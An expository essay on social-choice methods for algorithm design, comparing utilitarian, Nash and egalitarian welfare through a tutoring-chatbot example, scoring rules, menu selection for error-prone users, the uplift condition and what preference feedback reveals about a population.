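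One way to find them is for the software to repeatedly pick the best option for the current weights, then slightly raise the weight of whichever type is behind. In the example, the weights fluctuate around 5/11 and 6/11, and with small enough steps the software ends up choosing z about ten times for every y.

The Nash optimum also maximises a reweighted average, with weights proportional to each type's share divided by its utility. These weights are 5/9 for type A and 4/9 for type B. Under them, x and z tie, so again the weights don't determine the lottery.

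### Changing the shares

So far type A has made up 70% of users. If its share is p, the average utility is p for x, 1 − p for y and 0.5 + 0.1p for z. The utilitarian choice is y when p is below 5/11 (about 0.455), z when p is between 5/11 and 5/9 (about 0.556), and x when p is above 5/9. These thresholds equal the weights on type A in the two reweighted averages, because two options tie at each one.

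The Nash choice changes gradually. Below p = 0.5, the chatbot uses y with probability 1 − 2p and z otherwise. Between 0.5 and 0.6 it uses z alone. Above 0.6 it uses x with probability 2.5p − 1.5 and z otherwise.

| Share of type A | Utilitarian | Nash | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | y | 20% y, 80% z | 9% y, 91% z |
| 0.50 | z | z | 9% y, 91% z |
| 0.58 | x | z | 9% y, 91% z |
| 0.70 | x | 25% x, 75% z | 9% y, 91% z |
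| 0.90 | x | 75% x, 25% z | 9% y, 91% z |
| 1 | x | x | x |

Near the threshold, a small error in the estimated share does little harm to utilitarian welfare but makes a large difference to the minority, type B. If the designer believes that p is 0.55 when it is really 0.56, the chatbot uses z instead of x. Average welfare is then 0.556 instead of 0.56, while type B's utility is 0.5 instead of 0.

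Larger errors cause larger losses. A utilitarian designer who believes the population is evenly split when p is 0.7 also picks z, and loses 0.13. A Nash designer with the same false belief picks z too, but loses only about 0.012 in Nash welfare.

The egalitarian choice stays the same as long as both types exist. It changes abruptly if a type disappears, because a population with no type B users should get proofs, and it can change just as abruptly if a new type appears. Suppose that 1% of users belong to a type C, with a utility of 1 from x, 0 from y and 0.2 from z, while A and B keep their relative sizes. The best egalitarian lottery becomes a coin toss between x and y, which gives all three types 0.5. The mixed style disappears from the lottery, and the other 99% of users each lose about 0.045 in utility. The Nash lottery barely changes, with the probability of x rising from 25% to about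 27%, and the utilitarian choice remains x.

### What each objective needs

If every user had utilities of 0.7 for x, 0.3 for y and 0.57 for z, the averages and the utilitarian decision would be the same as in the original population. But Nash and egalitarian designers would always choose x instead of using a lottery, because everyone would prefer x. These designers therefore need to know which utilities for different options occur together in the same person.

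An egalitarian designer doesn't need to know the shares, but does need accurate utilities for the types that limit the solution. If the designer thinks type A gets 0.5 from z when it actually gets 0.6, the calculation gives z alone as the best decision, and the worst-off type gets 0.5 instead of 0.545.

### When the algorithm sees only rankings

Knowing each type's utilities is a strong assumption. People often find it easier to rank options than to put numbers on them, and an algorithm that recommends a film to a group of friends may have only their rankings. It may still be able to use earlier research on how strongly people tend to feel about their favourites and their last choices.

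In *Optimal social choice functions*, Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015) studied this case for utilitarian welfare. They assume that each person's utilities are drawn independently from the same known distribution, and that this distribution is neutral, meaning it treats all the options alike. Before anyone votes, the algorithm can therefore use the distribution to work out how much a first or last place is usually worth, but not which options are more popular.

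Under these assumptions, the best rule is a positional scoring rule. Each person's ranking gives every option points that depend only on its position, and the option with the most points wins. The best score for a position is the expected utility a person gets from the option they rank there.

An option's expected welfare is the sum of each person's expected utility for it. Because people are independent, the other rankings give no further information about how much a given person values the option, and because the options are interchangeable, the only relevant information in that person's own ranking is the option's position. The expected welfare can therefore be found by adding up the expected utilities of the positions the option holds across the rankings.

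The formal proof by Boutilier and colleagues uses H. Peyton Young's 1975 theorem, which identifies scoring rules by a few properties. One is consistency, which means that if two separate groups would both choose an option, the combined group must choose it too. The utilitarian-optimal rule has all the properties, so it is a scoring rule.

If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, three options divide that interval into four gaps with the same expected length. A person's first, second and third choices are then worth 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on average. Only the relative spacing affects the winner, so the scores can be rescaled to 1, 0.5 and 0. Scoring options in equal steps like this is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

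Other distributions can make the scores unevenly spaced. Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011), in *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, had already derived the utilitarian scores under the stricter assumption that a person's utilities for different options are also independent. They showed that when high utilities are more common than low ones, the gaps between scores are larger at the bottom of the ranking than at the top. For example, if the density of utilities rises linearly from 0, the second of three places gets 0.57. If the density falls linearly to 0, the second place gets 0.43, because the favourite stands out more.

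### Scoring rules for Nash and egalitarian welfare

*Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) extended the approach to all the power means. For a finite r, the best score for a position is the expected value of (u^r − 1)/r, where u is the utility of the option a person puts there. This gives the earlier utilitarian result at r = 1 and the expected logarithm of the utility at r = 0.

Power means other than utilitarian and Nash welfare don't split into one term per person, even after taking logarithms, so the result for them holds only as the population grows. Each person's influence on the mean then shrinks, and the formula becomes almost a sum. For Nash welfare, Armstrong and Mattei also give scores that are exactly optimal for any fixed number of people, although the scores change slightly with that number.

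For three options and evenly spread utilities, the logarithmic formula gives second place a score of 2/3. Suppose 70 type A users submit the ranking x, z, y for the three teaching styles, from best to worst, and 30 type B users submit y, z, x.

| Objective | Scores for 1st, 2nd, 3rd | x | y | z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (Borda) | 1, 0.5, 0 | 70 | 30 | 50 | x |
| Nash | 1, 0.67, 0 | 70 | 30 | 67 | x |
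| Egalitarian (veto) | 1, 1, 0 | 70 | 30 | 100 | z |

The utilitarian and egalitarian winners match the best single options under full knowledge, but the Nash winner does not. Type B gets 0 from x, so the true Nash welfare of x is 0, compared with 0.568 for z. The scores rely on the assumption that a last choice is usually worth something, which is false for type B, and this cannot be detected from the rankings.

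The egalitarian rule in the table is the veto rule, which picks the option that the fewest people rank last. Armstrong and Mattei prove that it is the only scoring rule that is asymptotically optimal for egalitarian welfare. As the number of people grows, its shortfall from the best possible rule becomes negligible compared with that of a random choice. The proof needs stronger assumptions than the utilitarian result does. Utilities must be drawn independently, across people and across options, from one continuous distribution. That distribution must have a finite mean and a positive density at its lowest value, so that very low utilities occur.

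The person who gets the least utility from an option has almost always ranked it last, because anyone who didn't rank it last has a lower utility for at least one other option. With three options, the utility of a last choice is the lowest of three draws, so if K people rank an option last, the lowest utility among them is the lowest of 3K draws. The expected minimum falls as K grows. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is 1/(3K + 1), or about 0.013 if 25 people rank the option last and 0.008 if 40 do. The best choice is therefore the option with the fewest last places, apart from an error that shrinks faster than the differences between rules.

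Apesteguia and colleagues had studied the same objective and found that the exactly optimal rule is generally not a scoring rule, because a minimum is not a sum of separate contributions. They proposed a scoring rule that approximates it. For three options and evenly spread utilities, its scores are 1, 0.75 and 0, which puts it between Borda and veto. The approximation replaces the distribution of utility at each position with an exponential distribution that has the same mean. An exponential distribution always has many values near 0, so even a person's favourite may be nearly worthless to them. Without that simplification, such cases are rare, and in a large population only last-place rankings matter.

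The practical effect of the veto result can be very small. With 10,000 people and evenly spread utilities, choosing an option with 100 extra last places lowers the expected minimum by about three millionths. When everyone's tastes are independent, any option leaves someone close to 0, so no rule can protect the worst-off person. In the tutoring example, the worst-off type gets 0.5 from z however many users there are, because all its members share the same utilities. The case for an egalitarian rule is stronger in such populations, but the theorem's assumptions exclude them. With 100 independent voters and a neutral distribution, a split into just two opposite rankings would essentially never happen.

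### Randomness and unknown utilities

Armstrong and Mattei also looked at rules that pick the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to the scores. If people are independent and the distribution is neutral, the best scores are 1 for first place and 0 for every other place, for every power mean. This means choosing one person at random and giving the group that person's favourite. In their experiments, randomised rules did much worse than deterministic ones.

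Armstrong and Mattei apply the welfare function to the option that wins each draw and then average over the draws, so a lottery can never beat the best single option. In the tutoring example, lotteries raised both Nash and egalitarian welfare because welfare was calculated from expected utilities. Armstrong and Mattei's result therefore gives a designer who cares about expected utilities no reason to avoid lotteries.

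Randomness can help even a utilitarian if the distribution of utilities is unknown and the designer wants to guard against the worst case. Boutilier and colleagues analysed this problem separately, assuming that each person's utilities add up to 1. Suppose there are ten options, half of the people rank a first and the other half rank b first. If the algorithm picks a, b's supporters may have a utility of 1 for b and 0 for everything else, while a's supporters value all ten options at 0.1 each. Option b would then produce eleven times as much total welfare as a. A coin toss between a and b would achieve, on average, more than half of b's welfare.

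With m options, a deterministic rule can choose an option that is worse than the best one by a factor proportional to m. Randomisation reduces this factor to roughly the square root of m, and no rule that uses only rankings can do much better. Randomisation helps only because the designer doesn't know the average utilities. A designer who knew them would pick the best option directly.

### How far the assumptions hold

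Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that independence and neutrality are unrealistic assumptions. Some options are more popular than others, and people who agree on one question often agree on the next.

Armstrong and Mattei used simulations with 100 voters and 20 options to test what happens without these assumptions. They searched for the scores that produced the highest welfare in 20,000 simulated elections, then measured how well those scores performed in another 20,000. When some options were better than others on average, the best scores had a similar shape to those in the theory, but became less similar as the differences between options grew.

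The theory was less accurate when the simulation placed voters and options at random points in a space and made utility fall with distance. This is a common model of political or aesthetic taste, in which people close together like similar things. The best scores then often differed greatly from the theoretical ones. When the space was a cube, the Borda count did almost as well as the optimised scores for every welfare function tested, but nobody has proved why.

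For distributions that no formula covers, Boutilier and colleagues suggest computing the scores from sample populations with known utilities. Finding the best scores for these samples is computationally hard in general, but they formulate it as a mixed integer programme, a type of problem that existing software can often solve. Their framework could also use other welfare functions, including the minimum. The method still requires some people's actual utilities, which rankings alone can't provide.

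## Choosing a short menu for people who make mistakes

Streaming services, search engines and navigation apps usually narrow a long list to a menu and leave the final choice to the user. A designer can treat each possible menu as a single option, whose utility for a type of user is the average utility that type gets when choosing from the menu. The methods for single options, including lotteries for egalitarian and Nash welfare, then apply to menus too.

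Menus are harder to optimise because there can be so many of them. With 70 options, there are more than nine billion possible menus of eight. People's mistakes also depend on which options the menu includes, so adding an option can make their choices worse.

### Menus for perfect choosers

With only types A and B, the tutoring chatbot could avoid all conflict by offering both x and y. Suppose there is also a type C (not the one from the previous section) that values only the mixed style, and the menu still has room for only two options.

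| | Share | Utility of x | Utility of y | Utility of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Type B | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Type C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If everyone picks the best option on the menu, the three possible menus give these results.

| Menu | Type A | Type B | Type C | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
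| x and z | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| y and z | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.6 | 0.74 |

Optimising each welfare function gives a different menu. The utilitarian menu leaves type C with nothing, and the egalitarian menu omits the largest type's favourite.

Each menu leaves exactly one type worse off, so an egalitarian designer can use a lottery to spread the losses. Type A loses 0.4 when x is missing, type B loses 0.5 when y is missing, and type C loses 1 when z is missing, so the lottery should leave out z least often. The expected losses are equal if the chatbot shows x and y with probability 2/11, x and z with probability 4/11, and y and z with probability 5/11. Every type then gets 9/11 on average, or about 0.82, compared with 0.6 for the worst-off type under the best fixed menu.

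The reweighting argument from the previous section shows that no lottery can do better. With weights of 5/11 on type A, 4/11 on type B and 2/11 on type C, all three menus have a weighted average of 9/11.

The lottery with the highest Nash welfare always shows x and fills the other place with y or z with equal probability. This raises Nash welfare from 0.81 to 0.86, with expected utilities of 1 for type A, 0.75 for type B and 0.5 for type C.

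### Building a menu one option at a time

When there are too many menus to check them all, a common shortcut is a greedy method, which starts with an empty menu and repeatedly adds whichever option raises welfare most. In the example, x, y and z alone give average utilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.61, so a utilitarian greedy method adds z first. It then adds x and ends with a welfare of 0.85, compared with 0.90 for the best menu.

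For utilitarian welfare and perfect choosers, the method never does much worse than this. Adding an option to a menu never hurts, and it helps less when the menu is already good. For type B, adding y to a menu of only x is worth 1, but adding it to a menu of x and z is worth only 0.5. Mathematicians call these diminishing returns submodularity. Averages preserve it, as *Randomized Greedy Methods for Weak Submodular Sensor Selection with Robustness Considerations* (2024) notes, so utilitarian welfare has it too.

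Suppose the best menu has k options. Adding all of them to the current menu would raise its welfare to at least that of the best menu. Because of diminishing returns, one of them must close at least 1/k of the gap between the two menus' welfare, and the greedy method adds an option at least as good as that one. After k steps, the remaining gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best welfare. For menus of two, greedy achieves at least 75% of the best possible average. As menus get longer, the guarantee falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. *Robust Submodular Maximization* (2017) credits this result to Nemhauser and colleagues in 1978.

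Egalitarian welfare has no such guarantee. Suppose there are two types of people and a menu can hold two options. Option a is worth 1 to the first type and nothing to the second, option b is the reverse, and option c is worth 0.01 to both. A greedy method picks c first, because a or b alone would leave one type with nothing. Whichever option it adds next, one type still gets only 0.01, although a and b together would give both types 1. Lowering the value of c can make the greedy result an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible.

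Choosing the menu is equivalent to choosing a few places to take measurements, such as sites for environmental monitoring, when the choice has to be good by several criteria at once. Krause, McMahan and colleagues (2008) studied that problem in *Robust Submodular Observation Selection*. According to *Robust Subset Selection by Greedy and Evolutionary Pareto Optimization* (2022), no method that runs in a reasonable time can, in general, guarantee any fixed fraction of the best worst-case score.

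To see why, suppose each type values several options at 1 and the rest at 0. The worst-off type gets 1 if the menu has something for everyone, and 0 otherwise. A method that guaranteed even 1% of the optimum would therefore have to find a menu with something for everyone whenever one existed. Finding such a menu is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

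Krause and colleagues' SATURATE algorithm avoids this problem when the designer can make the menu longer. It sets a target utility and caps each type's utility at that target. The average of the capped utilities reaches the target only when every type does, so the algorithm adds options greedily until the average reaches it. If the menu becomes too long, the algorithm lowers the target and starts again. The final menu serves the worst-off type at least as well as the best menu of the original length, but may be longer by a logarithmic factor.

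Ordinary greedy selection may also do better in practice than the worst case suggests. In experiments on choosing people to spread information through a network, *Robust Subset Selection by Greedy and Evolutionary Pareto Optimization* found that a greedy method was competitive with SATURATE and ran faster. The paper also cites a guarantee for a modified greedy method that depends on how correlated the objectives are.

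Lotteries make the egalitarian problem easier too. The method in the previous section repeatedly finds the best option for a weighted average, then raises the weight of whichever type is behind. With menus, a greedy method can find one that achieves at least 63% of the best possible weighted average. The resulting lottery over menus gives the worst-off type almost 63% of what the best lottery would. This guarantee does not apply if the designer has to commit to one fixed menu.

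### Two models of mistakes

A longer menu never hurts people who always choose their best option, but real people may pick the wrong film or route. Song and colleagues model this by giving each person a true ranking and a noisy one. The algorithm also has a central ranking, which may also be noisy. It shows the person the top k options in its ranking, and they pick the one that comes first in their noisy ranking.

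The researchers use two standard models of noise. In the Mallows model, a ranking becomes less likely as it puts more pairs of options in the wrong order. Its probability is proportional to exp(−φd), where d is the number of such pairs and φ is the person's accuracy. At φ = 0, every ranking is equally likely, and when φ is very large, the person almost never makes a mistake.

In the Plackett–Luce model, the person misjudges the value of each option by a random amount and ranks the options by these misjudged values. The chance of picking an option from a menu is then proportional to exp(u/β), where u is the option's utility and β is the scale of the errors.

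The models differ in which options people confuse. In the Mallows model, only the distance between two options in the ranking matters, so people often mix up their first and second choices even if the first is far better. In the Plackett–Luce model, the difference in utility matters, so people rarely confuse a very good option with a very bad one.

### Why a different ranking can help

In the route example, Alice chose correctly 90% of the time, which rose to 100% when the app hid the second-best route. The Mallows model shows the same effect. Suppose someone with an accuracy of φ = 1 has ten options and values only their favourite.

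| What the person sees | Chance of picking the favourite |
|---|---|
| All ten options | 63% |
| First and second choices | 73% |
| First and third choices | 84% |
| First and last choices | 99.9% |

An algorithm that shares the person's ranking shows their first and second choices, which are the easiest to confuse. An algorithm that ranks the person's favourite first and their last choice second does much better.

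Song and colleagues prove a general version of this. They take an algorithm that ranks two options in the same order as the person does, and swap the two in the algorithm's ranking. The worse option now appears more often in place of the better one. Because the worse option is easier to reject, the person picks the better option less often and every other option at least as often as before.

Theorem 1 follows from this. If both swapped options are worthless to the person, the swap helps, because picks move away from a worthless option towards better ones. If the demoted option is the person's favourite, the swap hurts. Applying this repeatedly to someone who values only one option gives Theorem 2. The best algorithm for that person puts the favourite first and the others in reverse order, while the worst keeps the others in order and puts the favourite last.

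The size of the benefit depends on the model of mistakes. In the Plackett–Luce model, two worthless options are equally likely to be picked by mistake, so swapping one for the other changes nothing. The expected loss depends on how much worse the other option on the menu is than the favourite. If it is worth δ less, the expected loss is δ/(1 + exp(δ/β)), which is δ times the chance of picking it.

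With β = 0.25, an option worth 0.05 less than the favourite lowers expected utility by 0.02, one worth 0.4 less lowers it by 0.07, and one worth 1 less lowers it by 0.02. People lose little by picking an option that is nearly as good, and they seldom pick one that is much worse. The loss is largest when the gap in value is about 1.28 times β. Type A therefore loses more when the chatbot pairs x with the mixed style, worth 0.6, than when it pairs x with y, worth 0.

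Song and colleagues show that swapping two options in the middle of the ranking hurts when people are very inaccurate or when both options are nearly as good as the favourite. Swapping can help when a third option is far more valuable than both, the swapped options are far enough apart in the ranking, and the person is reasonably accurate.

In one of their examples, a person with φ = 1 values four options at 100, 2, 1 and 1. The algorithm shows the person two of its top three options, usually the top two. Swapping the second and third options in its ranking helps the person, because a menu of their first and third choices is worth about 85 to them, while a menu of their first and second is worth about 74.

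The researchers also simulated menus of two drawn from four options, gradually increasing the difference in value between better and worse options. When the options were almost equally good, the algorithm's ranking hardly mattered. With moderate differences, the algorithm that matched the person's ranking did best. The reversed rankings did best only when the favourite was worth far more than the rest. A designer would therefore need to know how strongly people prefer their favourite before adding options that people are meant to reject.

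An algorithm that shortens the menu can help a person even if it has the same ranking as the person and makes mistakes just as often. Song and colleagues prove this for any menu that has more than one option but leaves at least one out. Because the algorithm and the person make mistakes independently, the algorithm often removes an option that the person would have picked by mistake.

### Maximising average welfare when people make mistakes

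By Theorem 3, the best algorithm for a whole population's utilitarian welfare has no noise. A noisy algorithm amounts to a lottery over menus, and its average welfare can't exceed that of the best single menu.

This assumes that the designer can choose the algorithm's ranking. If the ranking is fixed and bad, noise may help. In an example from Song and colleagues, an algorithm shows its top two options from a list of three, but only 1% of people value those two. The other 99% get nothing without noise, which sometimes puts the third option on the menu.

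Theorem 3 also shows that finding the best ranking is NP-hard, even if each person values only one option. That case would be trivial if people never made mistakes, because the designer could show the k most common favourites. Mistakes make it hard because some favourites interfere with each other.

The proof uses a population in which every type is equally common and has its own favourite. Some pairs of favourites are easy to confuse, so people who want one pick the other almost half the time. All other pairs are far apart in people's rankings, so people are unlikely to confuse them. The best menu then has k favourites with no easily confused pair, if such a menu exists. Finding one is the same as finding k points in a network with no direct links between them, which is NP-hard.

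The result concerns the hardest cases as the problem grows, but many practical cases are much easier. With 20 options and menus of three, there are 1,140 menus, so a computer can check them all. For larger problems, Song and colleagues write the task as a mixed integer programme with one yes-or-no variable for each option. They adapted a method that Désir and colleagues developed in 2016 to help shops decide which products to stock. The method calculates the chance that someone picks each option by building up their noisy ranking one option at a time, and repeats the calculation for every type.

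The researchers tested the programme on menus of two, four, six and eight options. In one test, with two types and between 10 and 70 options available, the slowest case took about 40 seconds. In another, with 20 options available and up to 720 types, the slowest case took about 170 seconds. The running time grew in proportion to the number of types. But the two types in the first test differed only in the positions of two options, so the times are weak evidence of how long the programme would take for large populations with very different tastes.

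A greedy method loses its 63% guarantee when people make mistakes, because adding an option can lower welfare. SATURATE's longer menus also become less attractive, since each extra option gives people another chance to choose wrongly.

### Making sure that nobody is worse off

Song and colleagues also study uplift, the condition that every type does better with the algorithm than when choosing alone from the full list. Complementarity, another common standard in this field, requires a person and an algorithm together to outperform either one alone. Song and colleagues explain in the conference version of their paper that complementarity suits tasks with an objectively correct answer, such as predictions. When the task is to help people find what they like, the algorithm alone has no score to compare against.

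Uplift and egalitarian welfare both protect people whom the average might neglect. Egalitarian welfare raises the utility of the worst-off type, which requires a common scale for comparing types. Uplift doesn't need one, because it compares each type only with itself. It is also a pass-or-fail condition, so two menus that both pass may leave the worst-off type with very different utility.

The tutoring example shows the difference. If people choose according to the Plackett–Luce model with β = 0.25, their expected utilities are as follows.

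| | All three options | x and y | x and z | y and z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Type B | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| Type C | 0.96 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Among the menus of two, the menu of y and z is still the best for the worst-off type. But it gives type A only 0.55, and A would get 0.92 by choosing alone. Every menu of two helps two types slightly and hurts the third a great deal, so no menu of two achieves uplift, and neither does any lottery over them. The designer should show all three options.

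A short menu becomes useful when there are more bad options to remove. If the full list also had seven worthless styles, types A and B would each get about 0.83 by choosing alone, and type C would get 0.86. A menu of x, y and z would raise these values to 0.92, 0.93 and 0.96.

If the designer measures each type's utility as its gain over choosing alone, uplift means that the smallest gain is above zero, so a designer who maximises the smallest gain will find an algorithm with uplift if one exists. But this approach needs a common scale, because it compares the sizes of different people's gains.

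### What uplift costs

Maximising the average can fail to achieve uplift when one type is rare. Song and colleagues describe a population in which 99% of people belong to one type and 1% to another with completely different preferences. They argue that the utilitarian algorithm will match the majority's preferences and hurt the minority.

The paper's Theorem 2 suggests that conflict between the two types isn't inevitable. Suppose the types have exactly opposite rankings, everyone values only their favourite, and the menu has two places. The best menu for the majority contains their favourite and their last choice. Their last choice is the minority's favourite, so the same menu suits everyone. Conflict is more likely when the majority also value their second choice and can't reliably reject a bad option.

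A separate simulation measures how much requiring uplift reduces average welfare. It has six options, with utilities of 1, 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0 from each person's first choice to their last. People differ only in how they rank the top three. Song and colleagues varied how similar these rankings were and how accurately people chose. The loss was largest when people agreed strongly (about 91% had the same ranking) and had an accuracy of φ = 1. In that case, the best average welfare was 0.989 without the uplift condition and 0.954 with it.

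The loss was therefore at most 3.5% in these tests. It was highest when most people were of one type, because the algorithm then had to give up something most people wanted in order to help a few. A utilitarian might object that the few gain too little to justify this. A supporter of uplift could reply that people have good reason to reject an algorithm that makes them worse off, even if others benefit.

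Deciding whether any algorithm can achieve uplift is also NP-hard, according to Theorem 4. In the proof, each type values just two options, and the menu must include at least one of them for every type. Checking a proposed algorithm is easier. If menus have a small fixed length, a computer can go through every possible menu, calculate each type's expected utility and compare it with what that type would get alone.

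Lemma 8 covers an easy case, in which each person values only their favourite option, the menu has room for every type's favourite, and at least one option is nobody's favourite. Showing every favourite and nothing else then achieves uplift, because everyone can still choose their favourite and has fewer options to choose by mistake. This algorithm also has the highest average welfare among algorithms without noise that achieve uplift, because leaving out a favourite would give someone nothing and adding an option that nobody wants would only cause mistakes.

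In this case, requiring uplift makes the designer's problem easier, because the designer only has to list the favourites. Maximising the average without that requirement remains NP-hard. But if there are more favourites than places on the menu, no fixed menu can achieve uplift, because someone's favourite will be missing.

### When randomness helps

A random algorithm can sometimes achieve uplift where a fixed menu can't. In the proof of Lemma 7, three types have different favourites, the menu has two places, and people choosing alone pick almost at random from a long list. Any fixed menu omits at least one type's favourite, leaving that type with nothing. Song and colleagues add noise so that the algorithm ranks the three favourites first with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Even the type with the lowest probability sees its favourite at least 1/8 of the time and picks it at least half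 of those times, so its success rate is at least 1/16, compared with 1/20 when choosing at random from 20 options.

A planned lottery would do better than noise, because the designer can choose any probabilities for it, while noise around one ranking still favours the options near the top. If the algorithm showed each pair of favourites a third of the time, every favourite would be on the menu two-thirds of the time, and every type would succeed at least a third of the time.

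Song and colleagues expect that a little noise will often be enough. When the algorithm occasionally shows an unusual option, people who want it can pick it, and most others will ignore it. This argument works best if the unusual option replaces something few people need, because the majority loses out if it replaces their favourite.

The amount of randomness needed for uplift also depends on how well people choose alone. Someone who values only their favourite can't succeed more often than the menu includes that favourite. If they would find it 63% of the time without help, the algorithm has to show it more than 63% of the time to improve on this. In the proof of Lemma 7, a small probability is enough only because people choosing alone hardly ever succeed.

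The researchers connect this result to temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's answers are. They suggest varying it by question and setting it lower where opinions are more diverse. Their example seems to support the opposite, because it requires randomness exactly when people have more favourites than the menu can hold.

### A test with sushi preferences

To see how the goals conflict with each other when tastes are real, Song and colleagues used a Japanese dataset of about 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They kept five kinds and looked for the best menu of three. The dataset has no utilities, so they gave each person's favourite a value of 4, the next 3, and so on down to 0. They treated the recorded rankings as people's true preferences and added Mallows noise to simulate mistakes.

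They compared three algorithms with no noise of their own. One maximised average welfare. Another used the top three items in the most common ranking. The third maximised the number of people who did better than they would alone, which is a weaker goal than uplift because some people may still do worse.

As people became more accurate, average welfare rose under the first two algorithms, but rose and then fell under the third. At most levels of accuracy, the algorithm that maximised average welfare helped substantially fewer people than the other two. Beyond a certain level, all three helped a smaller fraction of people as accuracy increased.

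Accurate people benefit less from a short menu because of how the choices are scored. Someone who always chooses correctly gets 4 from the full list, so no menu can make them better off, and one without their favourite makes them worse off. Someone who chooses at random gets an average of 2 from the full list, and does better with any menu whose options average more than 2 for them.

The most common ranking did fairly well on both measures, which is surprising because only 126 people (about 2.5%) gave it. But five kinds of sushi allow only ten menus of three, so a menu based on a few people's tastes may do well partly by luck, and a longer list of sushi would be a harder test.

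We also can't tell from the dataset how much of the variation in rankings comes from differences in taste and how much from mistakes in reporting them. Song and colleagues assume it is all taste. If some of it is error, the real population is less divided than the one in their test.

### Where the model may fail

The model assumes everyone is equally picky, which rules out the tutoring example, where type C cares only about z while type A is fairly happy with either x or z. If people differ in how picky they are, a good menu should include more of picky people's favourites, because others lose less by settling for a second choice.

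The model also treats a menu as an unordered set, although the researchers acknowledge studies of search engines showing that the order of results affects what people choose. Order matters for menus that deliberately include a bad option, because the favourite and the last choice make a good pair only if people reject the last choice wherever it appears. If many people take the first item, the algorithm has to put the right option first, and the right option differs between types.

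Finally, the designer has to know how common each type of user is. In the tutoring example with perfect choosers, x and y is the best utilitarian menu only while type C is less than half as common as type B. If the shares of types A, B and C were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the menu of x and z would have an average utility of 0.85, compared with 0.80 for x and y. A designer who underestimated type C's share and offered x and y would lose 0.05 in average utility and leave a fifth of users with nothing.

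## Which feedback reveals the distribution

A designer who doesn't know the types, their utilities or their shares has to infer them from people's answers. Asking more people makes the estimates more precise, but it can't distinguish between two populations that would answer in the same way. Feedback identifies a feature of the population if, with unlimited data, populations that differ in that feature would always produce different patterns of answers.

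Some objectives require the designer to identify more than others.

| Objective | What the designer needs to know | Feedback that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian welfare | Average utility of each option | One comparison per person, if everyone's preferences are equally strong overall; or one comparison with its response time, if everyone is equally cautious |
| Average utility minus a penalty for inequality | Average and spread of utilities | Two comparisons per person, or one graded comparison |
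| Nash welfare | All types, their shares and a zero point for each | The same, plus comparisons with having no algorithm |
| Egalitarian welfare | Which types exist, on a common scale | The same as for Nash welfare in principle, but rare types require very large samples |
| Best menu for perfect choosers | Which options appeal to the same people | Choices among three or more options, or several comparisons per person |
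| Best menu for people who make mistakes | The same, plus how often people choose wrongly | Repeated questions to the same people |

Every entry in the last column depends on assumptions about people's preferences and how they answer.

### Asking the same question twice

Two answers from each person can distinguish an indifferent population from a deeply divided one, which a single answer from each can't do. If indifferent people answer at random and people with strong preferences always pick their favourite, the designer can ask each person to compare x and y on two occasions. Some people in the indifferent population will change their answer, while everyone in the divided population will repeat theirs.

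| | x both times | y both times | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Half strongly prefer x, half strongly prefer y | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Each option still gets half of all the answers in both populations. The designer therefore has to record which two answers came from the same person, but doesn't need to record who that person is.

A utilitarian can ignore the difference between a divided population and an indifferent one if the opposing preferences are equally strong, but under Nash or egalitarian welfare the divided population needs a lottery or a compromise.

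People may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would make indifferent people look divided. The designer could leave a long gap between the questions or change the wording. The designer could also let people answer "no preference". *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) distinguishes lasting differences between people from indifference that a forced choice hides. If people choose "no preference" only when they are indifferent, one question per person is enough to tell the two populations apart.

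### When the majority prefers the worse option

Single comparisons can also give the wrong utilitarian choice. Suppose people's answers are logistic, so someone picks an option worth v more to them with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)). A tutoring company is considering a new style, which is worth 3 more than the current style to 60% of users and 5 less to the other 40%. The average change in utility is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.2, so a utilitarian should keep the current style.

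However, the new style wins 95.3% of comparisons among its supporters and 0.7% among its opponents, or about 57.4% overall. It would also win 57.4% in a population where everyone values it about 0.30 more than the current style. A utilitarian should adopt it in that second population, but the two populations cannot be distinguished by their overall win rates.

The logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. Someone who values an option 3 units more than the alternative picks it 95.3% of the time, and at 5 units more this rises only to 99.3%. The opponents' stronger feelings therefore have almost no effect on the result. Halpern and colleagues explain that this ambiguity arises unless the probability of picking an option is a linear function of the difference in utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise proves that designers can't, in general, learn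 average utility from anonymous comparisons.

Any rule based on one comparison per person will, for some population, choose an option with roughly a fifth of the best option's average utility if people pick an option worth 0.1 more to them 73% of the time. This follows from a bound by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, reported by Halpern and colleagues, which assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the probability of picking an option is a logistic function of the difference in utility.

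Asking each user twice helps distinguish the divided population from the uniform one, but doesn't fully identify the distribution. In the divided population, 54.4% of users would pick the new style both times, compared with 33.0% in the uniform population. But a third population, in which 58% of users value the new style about 3.43 more and 42% value it about 3.49 less, would give the same pairs of answers as the divided population's 60% and 40%, although the new style raises the third population's average utility by about 0.52.

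If the designer knows that there are exactly two types, a third answer from each person is enough to identify the distribution, because three answers give three measurements for three unknowns (one share and two utilities). But it would take thousands of people to tell the original population from the alternative, because the fraction who pick the new style all three times is 51.9% in the original and 52.7% in the alternative.

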